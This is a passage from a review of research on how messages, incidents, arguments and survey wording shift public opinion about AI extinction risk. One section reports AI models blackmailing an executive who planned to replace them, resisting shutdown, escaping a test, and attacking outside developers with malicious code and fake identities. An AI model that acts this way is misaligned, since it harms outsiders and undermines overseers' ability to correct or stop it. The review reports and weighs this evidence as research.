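We also can't tell from the Bayes factors what caused a change, because Hou and colleagues compared this group only with itself. They included it to check that a single reading session could shift opinions. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that answering the questions twice had some effect. The questions also changed for two of the three topics. Before reading, people said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, that humans may come to rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. Afterwards, they judged more extreme statements, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points, but that may only mean the later statements were harder to accept.

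However, four other groups in the study read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions. Their answers provide a rough comparison, which the researchers did not analyse.

| Judgment | Change after catastrophic texts | Change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

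Agreement about losing control fell in every group, but least among people who had read about catastrophe. Their score was about 0.2 points higher than expected compared with people who read about language models, the technology behind chatbots. It was about 0.6 points higher than expected compared with people who read about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The texts about catastrophe may therefore have increased fear of losing control after all.

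This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Someone who has just read about film recommendations may have those systems in mind when asked whether humans could switch AI off, which would explain the largest drops. Exclusions, mainly for failing a reading test, also removed 3 of the 100 people given the catastrophic texts but 38 of the 200 in another group, so the remaining people may have differed between groups.

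One result bears on whether reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The group that read about catastrophe did not change its views on six questions about whether AI will or should replace human workers and human company, and the Bayes factor favoured no change by 7 to 1. But the questions measured what people expected and preferred, not how much they worried about losing work.

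### Does human-like wording matter?

The study's main purpose was to test whether describing AI in human terms makes a difference. The four neutral groups, 718 people in all, read about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions in which AI systems "think" and "make decisions", and the others read the same information without such language.

The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures. One of these was fear of losing control, for which the data were about seven times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

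The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that human-like language may increase fears about the future by making imagined AI minds vivid, but says nobody has established this. Hou and colleagues' results are evidence against a large immediate effect. They don't rule out a gradual effect from hearing for years about AI that "wants" and "decides."

Readers who already know the subject may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short pieces on AI safety. The experts liked the pieces, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but afterwards they were only slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

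### Messages that move people to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

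Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important, and the scores are relative. A message that loses to one about children might still bring in thousands of signatures if people saw it alone. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also pull down a whole theme's average. Mental health's average was close to neutral without a line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people, so the size of a disaster does not by itself explain why the existential messages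 scored poorly.

The test did not measure whether people believed the messages. Someone may accept that AI could cause extinction but think a petition would do nothing to prevent it. So the results don't show that stories about children would convince anyone that extinction is likely, or that warnings about extinction fail to convince people.

The researchers also did not observe people's actions. Experiments on vivid messages by Collins and colleagues suggest that people are not always good judges of what will influence them. Trippenbach's focus groups point to the same problem. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

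Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers take extinction seriously and want regulation that would help prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to want the messages about existential risk to fail. But the test supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win rules that cover catastrophic harms too.

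Concern about a present harm could help to reduce the risk of extinction without changing anyone's mind about that risk. Some researchers give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. The researchers admit that governments might require only parental controls.

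### Distraction in politics

Governments and funders could still neglect present harms even if individuals do not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave out documented social and environmental harms. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but do not show whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

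Swoboda and colleagues consider the political version largely unsupported. They break it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a larger role in policy debates, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

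They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the surge of investment in generative AI in 2023. They point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held up after the warnings of 2023.

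These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, has come to a similar conclusion. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction, both in individual opinion and in policy, where he thought the camps concerned with present and future harms had often helped each other.

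Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless and spend the money elsewhere.

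## Does evidence of AI systems misbehaving change minds about loss of control?

In some safety tests, AI models deceived, threatened or sabotaged people without being told to. Such behaviour is closer to loss of control, where nobody can stop an AI system, than a chatbot giving bad medical advice is. Hearing about it seems to make loss of control more believable to some people, but the evidence comes from focus groups and opinion polls, and no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect.

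### The blackmail scenario and the July 2026 test

In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested AI models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them. The models had access to compromising information about the executive, and many used it for blackmail. According to a commentary from LawAI, five models from five companies chose blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of cases. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, which covers 16 models, reports that the researchers saw blackmail with all eight goals they tried. Many models also resorted to blackmail when they had no particular goal. Explicit safety instructions made it less common but did not eliminate it.

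In the second case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and it stopped every run within an hour of the first security alert on 28 July.

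People stayed in control throughout both tests. Compared with a case like Bowen Wan's, the tests add some evidence about propensity, one of the three conditions for a loss of control, because the models worked against people to reach a goal.

### How sceptics read these cases

Anthropic's researchers built the blackmail scenario to see whether models would misbehave, so the high rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. AISI's conditions were unusual too. It switched off safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, left internet access open and gave the agents no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the task made success within the intended limits appear impossible. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

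AISI has no model to sell, so the last suspicion is less plausible in its case. It accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour but says they don't fully explain it, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. It also cautions that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so 10 runs in 122 is not a rate to expect elsewhere.

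Another objection is that a model may be role-playing during a test. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model's attack on a company it believes is fictional is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real one. In the July test, AISI could not be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario and described its evidence so far as mixed, so role-play may explain some of what the agent did.

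Sceptics also object to the vocabulary. The Scientific American headline *AI agents went rogue again* suggests a rebellion. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers "genie behavior", which brings to mind a servant who grants a wish in a way the owner never wanted. AISI's explanation is closer to Schneier's, because it concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that human-like wording makes little difference to readers' fears. A reader can also accept Schneier's description and still worry about losing control, since even a system that isn't hostile can be hard to stop.

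### A real incident in front of focus groups

The closest test so far of the effect of such a case was partly accidental. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script in favour of AI safety rules.

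In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details emerged about an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

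The result fits support theory, since the story gave people a route to disaster that they had not considered. But in the second round Engagious also dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid, added a stronger one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more convincing. Participants were not randomly assigned to rounds or scripts, and people in a group influence each other. The summary also gives no figure for the size of the effect.

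The incident seems mainly to have changed how believable participants found the danger. Their support for regulation depended less on the incident. Even in the first round, they backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

Officials may respond similarly. Palisade Research, which has studied models that resist shutdown, writes that this work has given policymakers a "compelling, concrete example of the control problem". But Palisade is assessing its own work and gives no measurements of its effect.

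### Polls before and after the reports

Four pollsters each asked Americans the same question before and after reports of AI misbehaviour, or at least during the months when such reports were common. YouGov (2025) covers the spring of 2025, when the first accounts of blackmail appeared and Clark (2025) reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 414*, that OpenAI models had avoided shutdown. The other three comparisons cover the summer of 2026. They come from the Existential Risk Observatory, which asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and from Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Quinnipiac's earlier figure appears in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

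| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| Names AI as a possible cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (2026, after the summer's first incidents) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
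| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

YouGov's six-point rise is about as large as the margin of error for a difference between two polls of this size. The shares of people very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and lost creativity each rose by five points at the same time, which looks more like growing concern about AI in general than a reaction to blackmail tests. The public was also at least as worried two years before these tests as it was just after them. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

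The Existential Risk Observatory's question comes closest to the abstract risk, and the answers to it changed the most. With about 300 people in each survey, the ten-point rise has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI contributed, along with the summer's incidents and their coverage. Its figure had already risen from 15 per cent in April 2024 to 24 per cent in December 2025. A rise in the share who name AI unprompted also doesn't mean that more people think extinction from AI is likely.

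Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, so people can become more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their answer to it. The same September poll found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This is not evidence of a rise from YouGov's 43 per cent, because saying that AI could threaten human survival is a much weaker claim than saying it will end the human race. Even after a summer of news about agents that had exceeded their instructions, 52 per cent said they were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

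The change in the Reuters/Ipsos polls is within the margin of error, and the first disclosures came before the August poll. Reuters mentions a lot of other news that might have influenced the September answers, including a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over existential risk and local disputes about data centres.

Existing surveys may allow better comparisons. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI made its security disclosure on 21 July 2026. The survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) ran from 5 July to 1 August, so researchers could compare people who answered before and after the disclosure, as Tapiro and colleagues did with the crash in Tempe. They would need to check that the two groups were alike, because online surveys with quotas often fill the easiest quotas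 first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel, offers another baseline because it finished on 19 July, two days before the disclosure. Repeating its questions would show what changed afterwards, although other events could also explain the change.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Existing experiments do not show whether evidence of AI misbehaviour, on its own, changes minds about loss of control. Hou and colleagues gave people Anthropic's blackmail report together with other warnings, so their experiment cannot isolate the report's effect. Manoli and colleagues' story of an office saboteur made people expect more immoral behaviour from AIs in general, but the researchers did not ask about losing control. An experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to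 AI* (2025) had some participants read about Corion, an invented assistant that stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. It measured whether people thought Corion had a mind.

A direct test would randomly assign people to read one of five texts of equal length:

- an account of the July 2026 test that includes the conditions AISI had set
- the same account without those conditions
- a general statement that AI agents may deceive people to complete a task
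- an account of a human hacker who did the same things
- an article on a subject unrelated to AI or crime

If the first text had more effect than the third, that would mean the particular case matters, not just the idea. The difference in effect between the first and second would show how much the sceptics' points about the set-up influence ordinary readers. The fourth would show whether any story about hacking and fake identities makes people more fearful.

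All participants would then say whether AI systems could evade human control, whether they would tend to, and how likely people are to lose control of them within a stated number of years. The researchers would ask again a month later. To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need nearly 8,000 people altogether.

### Extended arguments

People can also come to fear a loss of control through an argument that contains no incidents. The Harvard event in March 2026 tested an unusually long argument of this kind. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

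Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The two differ because people chose from seven bands, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its band. The median could therefore move only by whole bands, and a few people moving above 60 per cent were enough to raise it by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and six moved down.

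A split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance. It could still reflect social pressure or the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour. A comparison group at a talk on another topic would have helped to measure these effects. People who would never choose to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might also react differently. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If all of them had kept their original view, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would have been about 4 points instead of 6.

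Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. The two groups' estimates had started at similar levels, so the first group did not simply have more room to rise. However, the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so some people whom Soares had persuaded may have decided in hindsight that they had known less than they had previously thought.

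Short written arguments change people's minds less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* showed each participant one of eleven texts and asked them to estimate the probability of extinction or disempowerment before and after reading it. In the main survey of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent. One text was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and participants rated it the third most compelling.

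When an earlier round listed counterarguments under each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them. This may be why the two results were opposite, though the audiences were also very different.

The argument that experts are worried did worst in the AI Impacts survey. Conservative focus groups reacted similarly to warnings from company heads, which suggests that appeals to authority are less persuasive than an account of what might happen. But the expert argument also included a 5 per cent chance of extinction, which may have lowered some people's estimates. Nobody has compared a real incident with a long argument in the same experiment, so the larger change at Harvard does not show that arguments work better than examples.

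Studies that ask people whether they have changed their minds produce larger figures. In a pilot by Wilson, 79 per cent said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had increased their concern. Concern is easier to shift than a probability estimate, and someone who has just read a warning may feel that "more concerned" is the expected answer.

### Do experts react differently?

Ten people at the Harvard event called themselves experts. Eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them. This is weak evidence that experts resist such arguments, because the group was so small, but people who have already heard an argument are plausibly less affected by hearing it again.

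*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, describes two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Others see future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. In the July 2026 test, an agent attacked outsiders after its testers had removed the safeguards. The first group would probably see that agent as a badly configured tool, while the second would probably see it as an early sign of what more capable agents will do.

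Field also asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals would give an AI system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown. Among experts who knew the concept, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Only about 23 people, roughly a fifth of the sample, knew the concept well, so the 12-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The gap was wider for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Fifteen per cent of those who knew that concept thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

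Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is just as plausible, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A person's job could also explain both their knowledge and their level of worry, since safety researchers need these concepts for their work and often chose that work because they were worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and although they were only about a tenth of all respondents, they may have been a large part of the small group who knew the terms. Only about one in ten of the experts Field contacted took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

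To find out whether knowledge changes minds, a researcher would have to teach the concept to a random half of the experts. Field assigned short readings at random, and even a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had no clearer effect than an ordinary news article about AI. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each of the four texts, and an experiment of that size would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations. None of the readings described a test in which a model misbehaved, so it is still unknown how experts respond to such evidence.

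### Would a warning shot settle opinion?

Some people who worry about AI expect a *warning shot*, an incident alarming enough to convince doubters but limited enough to recover from. The incidents of 2026 partly test that expectation. They reached the news within weeks of each other, involved real companies and resembled the danger researchers had described. Yet most of Engagious' participants had heard nothing about Hugging Face in August, and commentators who had followed the story disagreed about what it meant.

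Evidence from older technologies is mixed. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany reversed a recent decision to run its reactors for longer, and it closed the last of them in 2023. Britain approved a new nuclear plant in 2016. Both publics knew about the accident, but Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement that could use it to press its case. The drug thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, helped to pass a stricter American drug law in 1962, after senators had spent several years preparing one. These cases show how governments acted, which is only a rough guide to what the public believed. They are also a selective sample, because accidents are easier to remember when something follows from them. The record for self-driving cars is less selective. A pedestrian's death lowered trust in them for about a month, and a later crash in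 San Francisco had no visible lasting effect.

A warning shot may change people's priorities more than their beliefs. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, before the summer's disclosures. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. By October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. With so much agreement in principle, an incident could change policy by making AI a higher priority for voters, even if it persuaded nobody that extinction was more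 likely.

A contained incident can also reassure people. Someone who reads about the July 2026 test may conclude that the checks worked, since a volunteer turned down the code and the testers ended the runs within an hour. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

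## How much do comparisons and answer scales move estimates of extinction?

The way researchers ask for a probability can greatly change people's estimates of extinction from AI. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median estimate of 2 per cent when they answered in percentages, but people from the same sample gave a median of 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw a list of familiar events. Wording also affects the answers of AI researchers, whose estimates often appear in the news.

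### Why small probabilities are hard to judge

People get regular practice with probabilities such as 30 per cent, because weather forecasts use them and people then see whether it rains. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. Someone can be confident that extinction from AI is very unlikely without having a number in mind, so the first number they see can strongly influence their estimate.

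*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes an example of this vagueness from Karger, the institute's research director. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By Karger's account, she said she had to be an optimist and then suggested about 15 per cent. A 15 per cent chance of rain is low, but most people would refuse to board a plane with a 15 per cent chance of crashing.

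Asking people about a very unlikely event can also inflate their estimates. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people mostly treat such events as impossible, but overestimate their probability once asked to think about them. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something disturbs it.

A comparison can make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she knew something about both dangers. People know much less about how lightning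 compares with extinction from AI, which has no past cases.

### Percentages and odds

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates.

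In a follow-up survey, people from the public sample filled in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
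| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, in odds beside examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270. A government weighing costs against benefits would treat these as completely different problems. But the median fell by just under 2 percentage points, which is less than the rise in the average estimate at the Harvard talk.

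### What could explain the drop?

The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its survey which change lowered the estimates. *Anchoring*, the tendency to give estimates close to numbers one has already seen, is an obvious possible cause because some of the examples had such low probabilities. In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it.

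The list clearly influenced these people, but perhaps not through anchoring. They may have chosen the bottom of the list to say that extinction was as unlikely as anything on it. Karger acknowledges that they may only have meant that the risk was very low. If so, they had a firm opinion about how extinction ranked against the other events, but not about its probability.

Percentages also make tiny chances awkward to write. One in 30 million is about 0.0000033 per cent, which few people would think to type into a survey. Some respondents may already have believed the probability was tiny but had no easy way to express it until they could answer in odds.

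A related explanation is that people prefer round percentages. Suppose everyone thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in a million, and half of them round it to 0 per cent and half to 1 per cent. The average answer is then 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times what anyone believes. But rounding to 0 or 1 per cent can't produce a median of 2 per cent, because at least half of the respondents gave that answer or a higher one. Those respondents would have to be using figures such as 2 or 5 per cent loosely to mean "very unlikely", much as Khan seems to have used 15.

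Finally, respondents may have taken the follow-up as a hint that their first answer was too high, because the researcher asked the same question again with a list of rare events.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, and to see rare events, common events or no examples. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could take a second question as a hint.

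| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Rare examples lower estimates in both formats, and common ones raise them |
| Difficulty with decimals | Odds lower estimates even without examples |
| Preference for round percentages | Percentage answers stay at figures such as 1, 5 and 10, whichever examples people see |

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet asked experts or superforecasters the odds question. Both groups may be harder to influence, since many of their members had thought about these risks before. But the public's original answers were close to theirs, so similar percentages do not show that the experts' figures would stay the same in a different format.

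### The Statement on AI Risk

A comparison can affect people's judgment of a risk without giving them a number. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the Statement on AI Risk, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed it, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). The comparison might lead people to take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, or it might make AI seem harmless beside them.

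In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement on AI and 26 per cent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, also by Rethink Priorities, asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers and sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed. Of these 342, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, 23 per cent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Only 3 per cent dismissed the fear as science fiction.

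Many people objected to the comparison itself. One wrote of AI, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people were more likely than older ones to say other problems mattered more (43 per cent versus 28 per cent).

These replies don't prove that the comparison put people off. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may justify them afterwards. The statement mentioned nuclear war, which made it an easy reason to give. Some people might have rejected the statement on other grounds without the comparison. People who think nuclear war is a bigger danger may also still want governments to act on AI.

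Rethink Priorities recommended experiments to test whether messages that mention other priorities do better or worse. Researchers could randomly show people the statement with its original comparison, with a comparison to climate change, or with no comparison. Besides asking whether people agree with the statement, they would need to ask everyone the same separate question about extinction. This is because the statement makes a weaker claim without the comparison, so more people might agree with it even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

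### The 5 per cent figure from AI researchers

In early January 2024, news headlines reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure was the median answer in an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a 2016 survey in which researchers gave probabilities for outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was also 5 per cent in that survey, and again in a 2022 survey of 738 researchers.

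"E.g." makes extinction only one example of an extremely bad outcome, so the 5 per cent covers other disasters too. The list of outcomes may also have affected the answers. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people who divide probability among several options tend to lean towards giving each an equal share. A simple way to write this is:

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief

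Here n is the number of options and w is how strongly the person leans towards equal shares, from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1 per cent, and w is 0.2. With five options, the estimate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8 per cent. With two options, "extremely bad" and "anything else", the estimate is 10.8 per cent. Nobody has measured w for AI researchers, but even a slight lean towards equal shares could greatly inflate a small probability.

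The 2023 survey also included a direct question about extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that each participant received one of three versions.

| Possible cause of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

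Human inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Support theory offers one explanation for the higher answers to the question about control, which is that the question reminds people of a particular route to disaster. Some researchers may also have read it as asking what would happen if people had already lost control. The gap between the medians probably exaggerates the difference, because many people answer 5 or 10 per cent and a modest shift in answers can move the median from one to the other. The mean for the question about control was only about a fifth higher.

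Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference to the estimates. Researchers may think that extinction will come within a century or not at all, or they may have paid little attention to the date. In another of the institute's studies, a longer period came with a much higher estimate. Karger says that a group of sceptics put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, but gave a 30 per cent chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes within 1,000 years.

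The same survey can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on whether a news report says that the typical researcher sees a 95 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or that up to half of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The median also does not show how much experts disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It notes that people who make such estimates mean different things by "doom".

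### Does hearing the figure change people's estimates?

The 5 per cent figure could make people more or less worried, depending on their starting estimate. The median estimate in Rethink Priorities' earlier US survey was 15 per cent, so if people moved towards the researchers' figure, many would lower their estimates, while someone who started at 1 in a million would raise theirs. One of the short texts that AI Impacts tested included the figure, but the test compared whole arguments, so it can't isolate the figure's effect.

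To isolate the number's effect, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups, telling one about the median of 5 per cent, another about the median of 10 per cent from the question about control, and the third about neither. If the second group gave higher estimates than the first, the figure would have influenced them. Their response would not necessarily be a mistake, because people who know little about AI have some reason to trust those who study it. Two more groups could see the same numbers in an irrelevant fact, such as the share of researchers who work in a particular country. If these numbers also changed estimates, anchoring would be a better explanation than trust in experts.

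Other people's figures seem to have little influence on superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 went from 0.5 per cent at the start of the tournament to 0.38 per cent after months of debate, while the AI experts' median fell from 6 to 3 per cent. Karger recalls that when some experts based their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, superforecasters objected that these were just one philosopher's opinion.

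The experts' estimates fell by half, possibly for reasons other than persuasion. Karger suggests that news about AI safety could have reassured them, and more experts than superforecasters dropped out. The gap between the groups also shrank much less as a ratio than in percentage points. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end.

### What a poll figure can measure

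*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts. Karger thinks policymakers already assume some level of risk, so it is better for them to state the assumption and allow for more uncertainty. Unreliable estimates are also not evidence that the danger is small. According to Morris, some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, governments should plan for the higher figure.

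A poll is better at measuring how people rank risks than how large they think each one is. In the institute's survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40 per cent of its median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50 per cent when they answered in odds. Both medians fell by factors of more than half a million when people used odds, but the ratio between them barely changed.

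Repeated polls can also show whether opinion is changing, as long as the wording, the answer scale and the preceding questions stay the same. A rise from 5 to 10 per cent between two such polls would be evidence that opinion had changed, even if neither figure measured people's beliefs well. The same rise between a poll that asked about "AI advances" and one that asked about "inability to control" AI might come entirely from the wording.

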